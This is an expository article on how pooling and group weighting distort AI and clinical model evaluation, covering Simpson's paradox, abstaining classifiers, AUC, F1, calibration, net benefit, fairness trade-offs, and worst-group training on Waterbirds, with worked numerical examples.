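Even on a shared test set, the mix can differ if systems can decline cases. If systems X and Y get the same 500 easy and 500 hard cases, Y might answer all of them while X answers every easy case but only 50 of the hard ones. With the same accuracies as before, X is right on 475 of the 550 cases it answers, or 86.4%, and Y is right on 77.5% of its 1,000. X again looks better, although Y is more accurate on both kinds of case.

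Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, treat the declined cases as missing data. They propose comparing systems by a counterfactual score, the score each would have had if forced to answer everything. For X, that score would be 70%. If X picked the 50 hard cases at random, an evaluator can recover this figure by counting each of them ten times. If X answered the hard cases on which it was most confident, the evaluator also needs to account for whatever made X more likely to answer some cases than others.

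The estimate requires test cases that the system did not see in training, and the system must have some chance of answering every kind of case. If X always declines a certain kind of case, its results don't show how it would do there, however large the test set is. Whether the counterfactual score is the right one depends on the use. Choe and colleagues give the example of a free service that declines some requests and a paid version that answers all of them. A customer deciding whether to pay needs the counterfactual score, but a hospital that sends every declined case to a doctor needs the accuracy on answered cases and the fraction of cases the system answers.

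### When to compare within groups

Pearl (2013) argues in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* that whether a comparison within groups is better than a pooled one depends on what causes what, and that the same table can call for opposite conclusions. His example is a drug trial in which patients were not assigned to treatment at random.

| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
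| Group 1 | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Group 2 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Everyone | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

Suppose group 1 is men and group 2 is women. Men recover more often than women with or without the drug, and they were also more likely to take it. This makes the pooled recovery rate higher with the drug, even though the drug lowers recovery by 10 points within each sex. The comparison within groups is right here because sex is a confounder, meaning that it affects both who gets the treatment and who recovers.

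Now suppose group 1 is the patients with normal blood pressure after treatment, and group 2 is those with high blood pressure. The drug works by lowering blood pressure, so 30 of the 40 treated patients end up in group 1, compared with 10 of the 40 untreated ones. Comparing patients with the same blood pressure removes the benefit the drug provides. If no difference between the patients affected who took the drug, the pooled comparison is right, and the drug raises recovery from 40% to 50%.

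The same numbers could describe two AI assistants that each receive 40 randomly assigned requests. The first asks users to clarify vague requests, so 30 of its requests are clear by the time it answers. The second doesn't ask, and only 10 of its requests are clear. With the success rates in the table, the first assistant does worse on both clear and unclear requests but helps more users overall. Splitting the results by how clear the final request was would hide the first assistant's main advantage. It would be harmless to split them by how clear the request was at the start, since the assistants couldn't affect that.

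#### The back-door criterion

Pearl's back-door criterion, a rule for deciding when to compare within groups, has two conditions. The choice of treatment or system must not affect the property that defines the groups, and comparing within groups must block every link between the choice and the outcome, such as a common cause, except the effect of the choice itself. If both conditions hold, the evaluator can average the within-group results, weighting each group by its share of the whole population. This is standardisation with groups chosen for a causal reason.

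Checking that the property came first isn't enough. Suppose users choose between two chatbots, and an evaluator looks only at conversations that users rated. Enthusiastic users may leave more ratings and prefer the newer chatbot, while users with hard problems may leave more ratings and get worse answers. Even if enthusiasm and difficulty are unrelated among all users, they become linked among those who leave ratings, because a user who left a rating without having a hard problem is more likely to be enthusiastic. The newer chatbot would then get a larger share of easy problems among the rated conversations and look better than it is. The pooled comparison of all conversations would not have this bias.

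Pearl also cites a theorem to explain why reversals seem impossible. An action that makes an outcome more likely in every group must make it more likely overall, as long as the action doesn't change the groups' shares. This is the causal version of the result for shared test sets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers still debate whether his account explains the paradox correctly, but they don't dispute the need to separate causal claims from statistical ones.

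#### A reversal that goes away

Real datasets rarely specify the right way to group the data. In *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether projects accept an AI agent's pull requests more often when the requests credit a co-author, usually a human.

| Agent | Pull requests | Share with a co-author | Accepted with a co-author | Accepted without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
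| Codex | 21,799 | 1.2% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 89.4% | 47.4% | 6.2% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 95.9% | 55.1% | 21.6% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 69.8% | 66.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 76.7% | 60.2% | 55.1% |
| **All** | 33,596 | 32.0% | 53.8% | 79.8% |

The pooled rate is 26 points lower with a co-author, but four of the five agents have a higher rate with one. The exception is Codex, whose difference is small enough to be due to chance. Codex supplies nearly all the pull requests without a co-author, and projects accept most of its work. Kitagawa's method splits the 26-point deficit into a gain of about 15 points within agents and a loss of about 41 points from the mix of agents.

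Human co-authors may help less than these gains suggest. When Yu and colleagues compared pull requests within the same code repository, Devin's 33.5-point gain shrank to 1.6 points. Copilot's gain was still 36.2 points, but more than half of its pull requests without a co-author were unfinished drafts. Among Copilot pull requests with more than one commit (a saved set of changes), the gain was 4.8 points and could have been due to chance. But only 38 of these had no co-author, so the data are also consistent with a gain of up to about 20 points.

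The repository is a plausible confounder, because a project's habits can affect both whether people join in and which pull requests are accepted. The number of commits is harder to classify. Comparing pull requests with similar numbers of commits makes sense if people mostly join in once a draft is promising. But if people help by adding the commits that finish a draft, this comparison removes some of their real effect. It is impossible to tell which is true from the acceptance data alone.

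An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by running both systems on the same cases and counting the outcome of every case, including the declined ones. If that is impossible, assigning cases to systems at random makes the mixes similar on average, even for properties that nobody recorded. When neither is possible, the evaluator should group cases by properties that were fixed before the system acted and that affected which system got the case, such as task type or the difficulty of the original request, and compare the systems within each group. The main comparison should not group cases by properties that the system can change, such as conversation length or the number of attempts.

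## Metrics that cannot be rebuilt from group scores

Accuracy is an average over cases, so its pooled value always lies between the lowest and highest group scores. For the same reason, a system that scores highest in every group of a shared test set also scores highest overall. Many common metrics lack one or both of these properties. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), a guide to 32 measures, calls four results essential: AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome. AUC and calibration behave very differently from accuracy when evaluators pool groups.

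Statisticians call a measure collapsible if its value for a whole population is a weighted average of its values in the groups. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) applies the term to treatment effects and distinguishes two versions. In the strict version, the weights are the groups' shares of the population. In the looser version, they can be any positive numbers that add up to one. Accuracy is collapsible in the strict sense. Precision and F1 are collapsible only in the looser sense, with weights that depend on the system's answers. AUC isn't collapsible in either sense, so its pooled value can be higher or lower than every group's.

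### AUC

Many models output a risk score instead of a yes-or-no answer. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case, such as a patient who has the disease, gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining* (2025) separates measures that can be calculated for a single case from those that need more than one. AUC needs a pair of cases, so there are no single-case values to average.

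Pooling creates pairs that no group has on its own, in which the positive case comes from one group and the negative case from another. Let $a_g$ be group $g$'s share of all positive cases, $b_g$ its share of all negative cases, and $A_{gh}$ the chance that a positive case from group $g$ ranks above a negative case from group $h$. Then

$$\text{pooled AUC} = \underbrace{\sum_{g} a_g b_g A_{gg}}_{\text{pairs within groups}} + \underbrace{\sum_{g \neq h} a_g b_h A_{gh}}_{\text{pairs between groups}}$$

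The terms $A_{gg}$ are the groups' own AUCs. Their weights add up to less than one, and the remaining weight is on the terms for pairs between groups.

Suppose group A has 80 positive and 20 negative cases, and group B has 20 positive and 80 negative. A model ranks every member of A above every member of B and orders the members within each group at random.

| Positive case from | Negative case from | Pairs | Chance of the right order | Contribution to pooled AUC |
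|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1,600 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| A | B | 6,400 | 1 | 0.64 |
| B | A | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| B | B | 1,600 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| **All** | **All** | 10,000 | | **0.80** |

The AUC is 0.5 in each group but 0.80 in the pooled data. The model ranks cases only by group, with A above B, and this raises the pooled AUC because positive cases are four times as common in A. If half the cases in each group were positive, the same model would have a pooled AUC of 0.5. If it ranked B above A in the original data, its pooled AUC would be 0.20.

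A model that used only patients' ages could have a respectable pooled AUC for any disease that becomes more common with age, even though it would be useless for ranking a group of 60-year-olds.

A pooled AUC of 0.80 is still useful for some decisions. If a clinic can treat 100 of the 200 people and picks those with the highest scores, it will treat 80 of the 100 who are ill. But it will treat everyone in group A, including 20 healthy people, and none of the 20 ill people in group B.

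Unlike accuracy, AUC can reverse a comparison even when both models rank the same cases. Suppose a second model puts 70% of pairs in the right order, both within and between groups. Its AUC is 0.70 in A, in B and in the pooled data. It beats the first model by 0.20 in each group and loses by 0.10 overall. A third model might rank perfectly within each group but place all of B above all of A. Its AUC is 1 in both groups, and its pooled AUC is

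$$0.16 \times 1 + 0.64 \times 0 + 0.04 \times 1 + 0.16 \times 1 = 0.36$$

which is worse than random.

Pairs that compare people from different groups make up more of the pooled AUC as the number of groups grows. When positive cases are equally common in every group, the fraction of pairs within groups is one divided by the effective number of groups. With ten equal groups, 90% of the pairs compare people from different groups, so the ten separate AUCs determine only a tenth of the pooled AUC.

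A group's own AUC can also be hard to interpret because it depends on how much risk varies within the group. If nearly everyone in a group of elderly patients is at high risk, they are hard to rank by risk, even with a good model. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.78 between a subgroup's AUC and how common the predicted events are in it. The paper describes this as consistent with differences between the patients, but doesn't present those differences as the cause of the gaps in AUC.

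### Comparing cases across groups

Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou named the between-group terms $A_{gh}$ xAUC in a 2019 paper. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) recommends this kind of measure for checking whether a model systematically favours one group in its rankings. In the example, the xAUC is 1 for positive cases from A against negative cases from B. It is 0 for positive cases from B against negative cases from A, which means that every ill person in B ranks below every healthy person in A. Neither the group AUCs nor the pooled AUC would show this.

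The drawback of comparing each group's positive cases with every group's negative cases is the number of AUCs this produces. Four groups have 16, including each group's own AUC, and ten groups have 100. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose one value per group in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*. Their group-level AUC is the probability that the positive case scores higher than the negative case, among all positive-negative pairs in which at least one case belongs to the group.

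In the example, 8,400 pairs involve someone from group A, and the model orders 7,200 of them correctly. The group-level AUC for A is therefore 0.857, and by symmetry B's is the same. Both are higher than the pooled AUC of 0.80 because the pairs between groups, which the model mostly gets right, count towards both groups. The equal figures also don't show that every between-group mistake ranks an ill person in B below a healthy person in A. Wang and colleagues chose not to distinguish which member of a pair belongs to the group, to keep the measure simple. An evaluator still needs the xAUC values to see whom the mistakes hurt.

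#### Results for the PREVENT equation

Wang and colleagues applied the measure to PREVENT, the American Heart Association's equation for estimating cardiovascular risk. They used the health records of 166,088 people, of whom 2,934 developed atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease, in which deposits narrow the arteries. Besides AUC, they calculated the concordance index, which is the chance that, of two people, the one who had the event earlier also had the higher predicted risk. Like AUC, it has a version within each group and a group-level version.

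| Group | Concordance within group | Group-level concordance | AUC within group | Group-level AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public insurance | 0.683 | 0.630 | 0.676 | 0.825 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.779 | 0.841 | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| Not Hispanic or Latino | 0.789 | 0.775 | 0.777 | 0.785 |
| Asian | 0.769 | 0.840 | 0.785 | 0.710 |
| Black | 0.777 | 0.765 | 0.772 | 0.790 |
| White | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.773 | 0.789 |

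Within groups, the equation seems to work about equally well for Asian, Black and White people. The group-level measures differ between Asian people and the other two groups, but in opposite directions. Group-level concordance is 0.07 higher for Asian people than for White people, while AUC is 0.08 lower. The results for Hispanic people reverse in the same way.

The disagreement is largest for people with public insurance. Their concordance drops from 0.683 to 0.630 when comparisons with other groups are included, and their deficit relative to people with private insurance grows from 0.104 to 0.186. Their AUC rises from 0.676 to 0.825.

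AUC and the concordance index compare different pairs of people. AUC counts everyone without a recorded event as a negative case, however briefly they were followed. The concordance index uses a pair only if the second person was still under observation when the first had the event, so people with short follow-up appear in fewer pairs. Differences in follow-up between groups could therefore make the measures differ, though it is unclear whether they explain a difference this large. Wang and colleagues conclude that their measures reveal disparities that comparisons within groups miss. The figures show that comparisons between groups matter, but they don't establish whether PREVENT ranks Asian, Hispanic or publicly insured people better or worse than everyone else.

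### Recall, precision and F1

For systems that give a yes-or-no answer, recall is the fraction of positive cases that the system flags, and precision is the fraction of flagged cases that are positive. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correctly flagged}}{\text{flagged} + \text{positive cases}}$$

In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 1,000 people. In both, the system flags 80% of positive cases and wrongly flags 10% of negative ones. The only difference is that half of group A is positive, compared with 5% of group B.

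| | Group A | Group B | Unweighted average | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive cases | 500 | 50 | | 550 |
| Flagged | 450 | 135 | | 585 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 40 | | 440 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 88.9% | 29.6% | 59.3% | 75.2% |
| F1 | 0.842 | 0.432 | 0.637 | 0.775 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 89.5% | 87.25% | 87.25% |

The two averages agree for accuracy because the groups are equally large. For F1 they are 0.14 apart, because pooling weights each group by its flagged cases plus its positive cases, which gives group A 84% of the weight. Judged by F1, the system also appears to serve group B much worse than A, although it detects the same fraction of positive cases in both and has a higher accuracy on B. Most of the people it flags in B are healthy because so few people in B are ill.

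A third way to summarise the same results is to average the two precisions and the two recalls, then calculate F1 from those averages, which gives 0.68. *Model validation in machine learning* includes the rule for combining results among the details that a transparent report must state. "Average F1" is too vague because it does not specify which rule was used.

The group weights in precision and F1 depend partly on which cases the system flags, so two systems can have different weights on the same test set. One system can then score higher in every group but lower on the pooled data. In the next example, each group has 100 positive cases.

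| | Flagged in A | Correct in A | F1 in A | Flagged in B | Correct in B | F1 in B | Pooled F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 150 | 95 | 0.76 | 20 | 18 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| System Y | 70 | 66 | 0.78 | 300 | 62 | 0.31 | 0.45 |

Y has the higher F1 in both groups, but its pooled F1 is 0.16 lower. It flags many more people in group B, where both systems have a low F1, and this increases B's weight in its pooled score.

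Recall can't reverse like this, because its weights are the groups' shares of the positive cases, which are the same for every system. But these weights complicate standardisation. A hospital that wants to estimate recall for its own patients has to weight the groups by their expected shares of the positive cases, not their shares of patients. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) proves a version of this for individuals, weighting each person in the target population by their probability of being a positive case. The corresponding calculation for AUC weights each pair of people by the probability that the first is positive and the second negative.

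### Calibration

A risk model is well calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk for everyone in two groups of 1,000 people each. In group A, 300 people have the event, and in group B only 100 do. The predicted and actual totals are both 400, so the pooled result looks perfect, even though the model underestimates the average risk in group A by 10 percentage points and overestimates it in group B by the same amount.

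*Evaluation of clinical prediction models* (2026) describes several measures of calibration, and at least two of them would not show this failure in the pooled data. The ratio of observed to expected events is 1 overall, although it is 1.5 in group A and 0.5 in group B. The integrated calibration index, a stricter measure, compares predictions with outcomes at each level of predicted risk. It also shows no error, because everyone here has a predicted risk of 20% and 20% of them had the event.

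To rule out such cancellation, *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) focuses on calibration within groups. A model is calibrated within groups if, among the members of any group who receive a given predicted risk, the fraction who have the event equals that risk. The model in the example fails this test in both groups.

Pooling can raise or lower AUC, but it can only make calibration error look smaller, provided that the evaluator uses the same bands of predicted risk for each group and for the pooled data. Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed risk across those bands. The pooled error is never larger than the average of the group errors weighted by cases, because errors in opposite directions cancel when groups are combined. The clinical model with the correlation of −0.78 had an expected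 calibration error of 0.096 in its youngest age group and 0.173 in its oldest. If it overestimated risk at some ages and underestimated it at others, its pooled error could be lower than the error in any age group.

### Net benefit

Doctors often use a risk model by treating everyone whose predicted risk is above a threshold. Net benefit measures whether this does more good than harm. It counts the true positives and subtracts the false positives at an exchange rate set by the threshold $t$:

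$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{N} - \frac{t}{1-t} \times \frac{\text{false positives}}{N}$$

When net benefit is calculated at a threshold of 20%, four false positives cancel one true positive. Net benefit is a plain average over cases, so it pools the way accuracy does. But a clinic needs to know whether the model is better than doing without it. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models* therefore subtracts the net benefit of the best default, which is either to treat everyone or to treat no one, and this difference is not a plain average over cases.

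Suppose 40 of the 100 people in group A and 5 of the 100 in group B are ill, and each false positive cancels a quarter of a true positive. Doctors using a model treat everyone in A and no one in B. That is already the best default in each group, so the model adds nothing. In the pooled data, the best single default is to treat all 200 people, which is worth $45 - 155/4 = 6.25$ true positives, while using the model is worth $40 - 60/4 = 25$. The pooled gain is therefore 18.75 true positives, although the gain is zero in both groups. The pooled gain is real if the clinic would otherwise treat everyone alike, but not if doctors already decide by group. The pooled gain over the best default is never below the average of the group gains, because the default can differ between groups but must be the same for everyone in the pooled population.

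A small pooled gain can also hide a loss in one subgroup. A case study in *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (2026) uses a threshold of 3%, chosen because the model's gain there is positive for one sex and negative for the other. The overall gain is 0.00092, or about one extra true positive per 1,100 people.

Pooling also assumes that treating a true positive is worth the same in both groups. According to the paper, with equal numbers of men and women, the pooled result would favour the wrong strategy only if treatment were worth more than 2.156 times as much to a man who needs it as to a woman who does. The evidence suggests a ratio of 1.867, so the pooled choice is still correct in this case. Recalibrating the model separately for men and women could remove the loss in one sex, since a well-calibrated model should do no worse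 than the default.

### Word error rate

Suppose a speech recognition test set contains one lecture of 2,000 words and 50 voice commands of 10 words each, all from different speakers. The software makes 100 errors in the lecture, a rate of 5%, and 150 in the commands, a rate of 30%. The pooled rate is

$$\frac{100 + 150}{2000 + 500} = 10\%$$

If the errors are spread evenly over the commands, the average of the 51 recordings' error rates is 29.5%. The pooled rate is only 10% because the lecturer, one of the 51 speakers, spoke 80% of the words and so has 80% of the weight. A developer estimating how many corrections a typist would need to make per page should use the pooled rate, but 29.5% is closer to the error rate for a typical user.

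The average over recordings is more sensitive to very short ones. If someone says "yes" and the software adds two words, the error rate for that recording is 200%, and it counts as much as the rate for a whole lecture. When speakers have several recordings each, adding up each speaker's errors and words before averaging over speakers reduces this problem.

### How pooling weights each metric

The last column of the table applies to two systems tested on the same cases. For calibration measures, "better" means closer to perfect calibration.

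| Metric | Weight of each group when pooled | Pooled value compared with the group values | Can a system be better in every group but worse overall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, net benefit | Share of cases | Within their range | No |
| Brier score (mean squared error of predicted probabilities) | Share of cases | Within their range | No |
| Recall | Share of positive cases | Within their range | No |
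| Specificity (fraction of negative cases not flagged) | Share of negative cases | Within their range | No |
| Word error rate | Share of words spoken | Within their range | No |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases | Within their range | Yes |
| F1 | Share of flagged plus positive cases | Within their range | Yes |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | Share of expected events | Within their range | Yes |
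| Calibration error | No fixed weights, because opposite errors cancel | Can be below all of them | Yes |
| Gain in net benefit over the best default | No fixed weights, because the best default can differ by group | Can be above all of them | No |
| AUC | No set of group weights, because pairs between groups also count | Can be above or below all of them | Yes |

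## What each weighting says about fairness

Choosing the weights is partly a moral decision, because it determines whose errors matter most when a developer can't help everyone. Suppose a system has 900 users in a large group and 100 in a small one, and is right for 95% of the large group and 60% of the small group. Its developer is considering four new versions. The best value in each column is in bold.

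| | Large group | Small group | Total errors | Pooled score | Unweighted average | Worst-group score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 60% | 85 | 91.5% | 77.5% | 60% | 35 points |
| Version 1 | **97%** | 45% | **82** | **91.8%** | 71% | 45% | 52 points |
| Version 2 | 90% | 66% | 124 | 87.6% | **78%** | 66% | 24 points |
| Version 3 | 70% | **67%** | 303 | 69.7% | 68.5% | **67%** | 3 points |
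| Version 4 | 60% | 60% | 400 | 60% | 60% | 60% | **0 points** |

A different version scores best on each of the four measures. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, describe part of the choice between measures with a single number, the weight a planner gives one group's error when averaging the errors of two groups. If 90% of people belong to that group, a weight of 0.9 counts people equally and a weight of 0.5 counts groups equally. They interpret the weight as the relative social cost of errors in the two groups, and note that some researchers use values in between.

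Analysts who leave the weights unstated are still choosing them. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* points out that every measure of inequality involves a weighting, even if only an implicit one. It suggests trying several suitable measures to see whether the policy decision changes, which it does every time in the table above.

### Counting each person once

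The pooled score gives every person's outcome the same weight. If the test set has the same mix of groups as the users, the score also predicts the total number of errors. Version 2 makes 39 more errors than the original, and if each error is a missed cancer, 39 more people go untreated. It would be hard to justify this to them by saying that they belong to a large group. Any other weighting makes errors for some people count more than errors for others. With equal weights for the two groups, an error for someone in the small group counts as much as nine errors in the large group.

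Self-interest is also an argument for pooling, because someone who didn't know which group they would belong to and wanted the best chance of a right answer would choose the version with the highest pooled score.

But the pooled score doesn't show how errors are distributed between the groups. The original system's 85 errors would give the same score if everyone had an 8.5% chance of an error, instead of 5% in the large group and 40% in the small one. The difference matters more when people use a system repeatedly. Over ten uses, members of the large group would average 0.5 errors each, compared with four for members of the small group.

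The pooled score can also rise when a small group loses far more per person than a large group gains. Compared with the original, Version 1 is right for 18 more people in the large group and wrong for 15 more in the small one, so its pooled score is 0.3 points higher. But accuracy falls by 15 points in the small group and rises by only 2 in the large one. If the small group has a share $p$ of the people, a one-point gain for everyone else raises the pooled score as long as the small group loses less than $(1-p)/p$ points. That limit is 9 points for a group of 10% and 99 points for a group of 1%.

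### Counting each group once

The unweighted average gives every group equal influence, however few members it has. This suits a developer who wants a translation service to work in every language, including those with few speakers. That developer would reject version 1, because its unweighted average is 6.5 points below the original's.

Its main weakness is that the result depends on how the evaluator draws the groups, as in the three-group example. The original system's pooled score is 91.5% under every division in the next table.

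| Division of the same 1,000 people | Unweighted average |
|---|---|
| Large group whole, small group split into two groups of 50 | 71.7% |
| Both groups whole | 77.5% |
| Large group split into three groups of 300, small group whole | 86.25% |
| Large group split into nine groups of 100, small group whole | 91.5% |

These figures assume that each part of a split group has the same accuracy as the whole. Whoever defines the groups also determines how much weight their members get in the unweighted average. Splitting the large group in three raises its members' share of the total weight from half to three quarters. Splitting it in nine makes all ten groups the same size, so the unweighted average equals the pooled score.

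Choosing the groups before testing doesn't settle which division is right. For example, an evaluator might treat Asian people as one group or report separately on people of Chinese, Indian and Filipino descent. Both divisions are reasonable, but they give different averages.

### Putting the worst-off group first

A developer who maximises the worst-group score sets a minimum level of service. This minimum holds for any mix of the same groups, because an average can't be lower than the lowest score in it. The worst-group score is useful when nobody knows who the future users will be, as long as the system's performance within each group doesn't change.

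Minimizing the worst group's error also has an advantage over making all groups' error rates equal, as *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) shows. Suppose the lowest possible worst-group error is 20%. Any model with equal error rates then has an error of at least 20% in every group, because its worst-group error is the rate all groups share. The model with the lowest worst-group error has an error of at most 20% in every group, so every group does at least as well under it as under any model with equal error rates.

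The drawback is that results for everyone else don't count. Version 3 is right for one more person in the small group than version 2, but wrong for 180 more in the large group. Many models can also have the same worst-group score but treat the other groups very differently. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) proposes breaking such ties by choosing the model that does best for the second-worst group, and so on. Tie-breaking wouldn't rule out version 3, since its worst-group score is one point higher than version 2's. For cases like this, *Minimax Group Fairness* also gives an algorithm that relaxes the worst-group requirement to improve overall accuracy.

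When two models do worst on different groups, an improvement in the worst-group score doesn't measure how much any particular group has gained. Small groups also tend to look worst by chance, which exaggerates measured gaps.

### Closing the gap by levelling down

Version 4 eliminates the gap by making 315 more errors in the large group, and it helps nobody in the small one. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use the term "levelling down" for losses to a better-served group that bring no benefit to a worse-served one.

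Their main example is a model that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases in Black patients than in white patients. Suppose it finds 70% of the cases in Black patients and 90% in white patients. Its developers can flag more Black patients whose risk is borderline, which finds more cancers but causes more false alarms. Say this raises the share of cases found in Black patients to 80%, and going further would cause too many false alarms. The developers could close the remaining gap by flagging fewer white patients. The model would then miss ten more cancers for every 100 white patients who develop the disease, without finding any more in Black patients.

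Developers may do this without intending to. A requirement of equal recall doesn't set a level, so it is met whether recall is 90% in both groups or 10% in both. Developers usually choose the most accurate model that meets the requirement. Changing a decision reduces accuracy a little in borderline cases and more in clear ones. Changing a few borderline decisions in each group therefore loses less accuracy than changing many decisions in one group, where the borderline cases would soon run out.

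Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Both narrowed the gap between groups by raising the disadvantaged group's result and lowering the advantaged group's. They also cite a study of image models in which most fairness methods lowered average recall in every group. All of these results would look like progress in a report that gives only the gap.

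Critics of levelling down accept the gap between groups as a warning sign but object to using it to choose which model to deploy. They propose a minimum rate for every group instead, such as finding at least 80% of cancers. Developers could then raise the rate for Black patients to 80% and leave it at 90% for white patients. The objection to levelling down is strongest in fields like medicine, where a better result for one patient doesn't make another worse off. When people compete for a fixed number of jobs, an advantage for one group is a disadvantage for the rest, so the gap itself matters more.

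#### Evidence from audits

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) measured levelling down on four prediction tasks based on US census surveys. One tested method sets a separate decision threshold for each group to make true and false positive rates as equal as possible across groups. It lowered accuracy by 13.3 points both for the whole population and for the worst-off combination of race and sex. Balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, fell by 5.7 points for the population and 3.2 points for the worst-off group.

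The method can't raise performance in every group to that of the best-served one. Equal rates have to be achievable in all groups, including the one whose outcomes are hardest to predict, so performance in the other groups falls towards that group's level.

However, an auditor who limited the loss of accuracy would have rejected most of these models and avoided much of the damage. Tomar found that when the method narrowed a gap by race or sex, the model's accuracy was within one point of an ordinary model's in only 1.7% of cases. When results for combinations of race and sex got worse, the method's worst-off group differed from the ordinary model's in 73% of cases. But two ordinary models that differed only in their random seed had different worst-off groups in 58% of comparisons, so most of this change is noise.

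A rule about gaps can have the same effect outside the laboratory. Meta agreed in a legal settlement to reduce differences between the people who were eligible to see certain ads and those who saw them. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the company's system reduced these differences on the settlement's metrics. The system also made the ads more expensive, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The metrics did not require the total number of views to stay the same.

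*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) compares the two goals in a model of decisions to accept or reject people, with a separate threshold for each group. In this model, putting more weight on the worst-off group never lowers any group's acceptance rate, but putting more weight on keeping the gap between groups small can lower the advantaged group's rate. The first result depends on the separate thresholds. When all groups share one model, helping the worst-off group can harm the others, as in version 3.

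### How weights shape a system in training

Weights also affect what a system learns. During training, a model receives a loss for each example, a number that is larger the worse its answer. Writing $L_g$ for the average loss in group $g$, a developer can minimise any of three quantities:

$$\text{average loss} = \sum_{g} w_g L_g \qquad \text{equal group weights} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g} L_g \qquad \text{worst-group loss} = \max_g L_g$$

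These correspond to the pooled score, the unweighted average and the worst-group score. Ordinary training uses the first.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) compares all three. Its method for minimizing the worst-group loss gives each group a weight and raises the weights of groups with high losses during training, so the model learns most from the groups it currently performs worst on.

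#### The Waterbirds experiment

The Waterbirds dataset tests whether a model can tell waterbirds from landbirds. Its images were made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds were on water and 95% of landbirds were on land. A model can therefore classify most of these images correctly from the background alone.

The training set has 4,795 images in four groups. Roughly 3,500 show landbirds on land, 1,060 show waterbirds on water and 180 show landbirds on water. Only 56, or 1.2%, show waterbirds on land. A model could get every image in this last group wrong and still be 98.8% accurate on that mix.

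Training on the worst-group loss was not enough by itself. Large neural networks can fit every training image, leaving almost no loss in any group, so their failures appear only on new images. With standard settings, ordinary training reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but 60.0% in the worst group. Worst-group training raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, both methods scored 41.1% in the worst group.

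Worst-group training worked much better when Sagawa and colleagues prevented the models from fitting the training data perfectly, either with a strong penalty on large parameters or by stopping training early. A model that can't fit all the training data has to make errors on some of it. With the strong penalty, ordinary training on Waterbirds reached 97.6% accuracy on the training images overall but 35.7% on the worst group. On the worst group of test images, accuracy was 21.3% with ordinary training and 84.6% with worst-group training.

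The next table gives test results for each method after tuning. Each cell shows average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy. The CelebA task was to recognise blond hair, and blond men were the smallest group. In MultiNLI, models judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, and words such as "never" are a misleading clue.

| Dataset | Smallest group | Average loss | Equal group weights | Worst-group loss |
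|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 of 206,175 | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Equal group weights gave most of the benefit on the two image datasets but none on MultiNLI, where worst-group accuracy was slightly lower than with ordinary training. Groups can differ in difficulty as well as size, and equal weights correct only for size.

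Someone who counts each image once would still prefer ordinary training on Waterbirds, because worst-group training makes 35 more errors in total for every 1,000 images in the training mix. If waterbirds on land were the worst group, they would account for about 12 of those images, and worst-group training would get about three more of them right. The stronger argument for worst-group training is that the mix may change, and a model that relies on backgrounds will fail more often if more birds appear in unusual places.

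#### Which mix the reported average uses

For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues calculated average accuracy by weighting the four group accuracies by the groups' shares of the skewed training set. This average is not the fraction of test images that the models got right, because they put half of each kind of bird on each background in the test set to measure the rare groups more precisely.

With ordinary training, the worst group's accuracy is 63.7%. If that group was waterbirds on land, its errors lower the reported average by only 0.4 points. If waterbirds were as common in the test set as in training, the same errors would lower the plain test accuracy by about 4 points. That accuracy could then be at most about 96%, compared with the reported 97.0%, and any errors on landbirds on water would lower it further.

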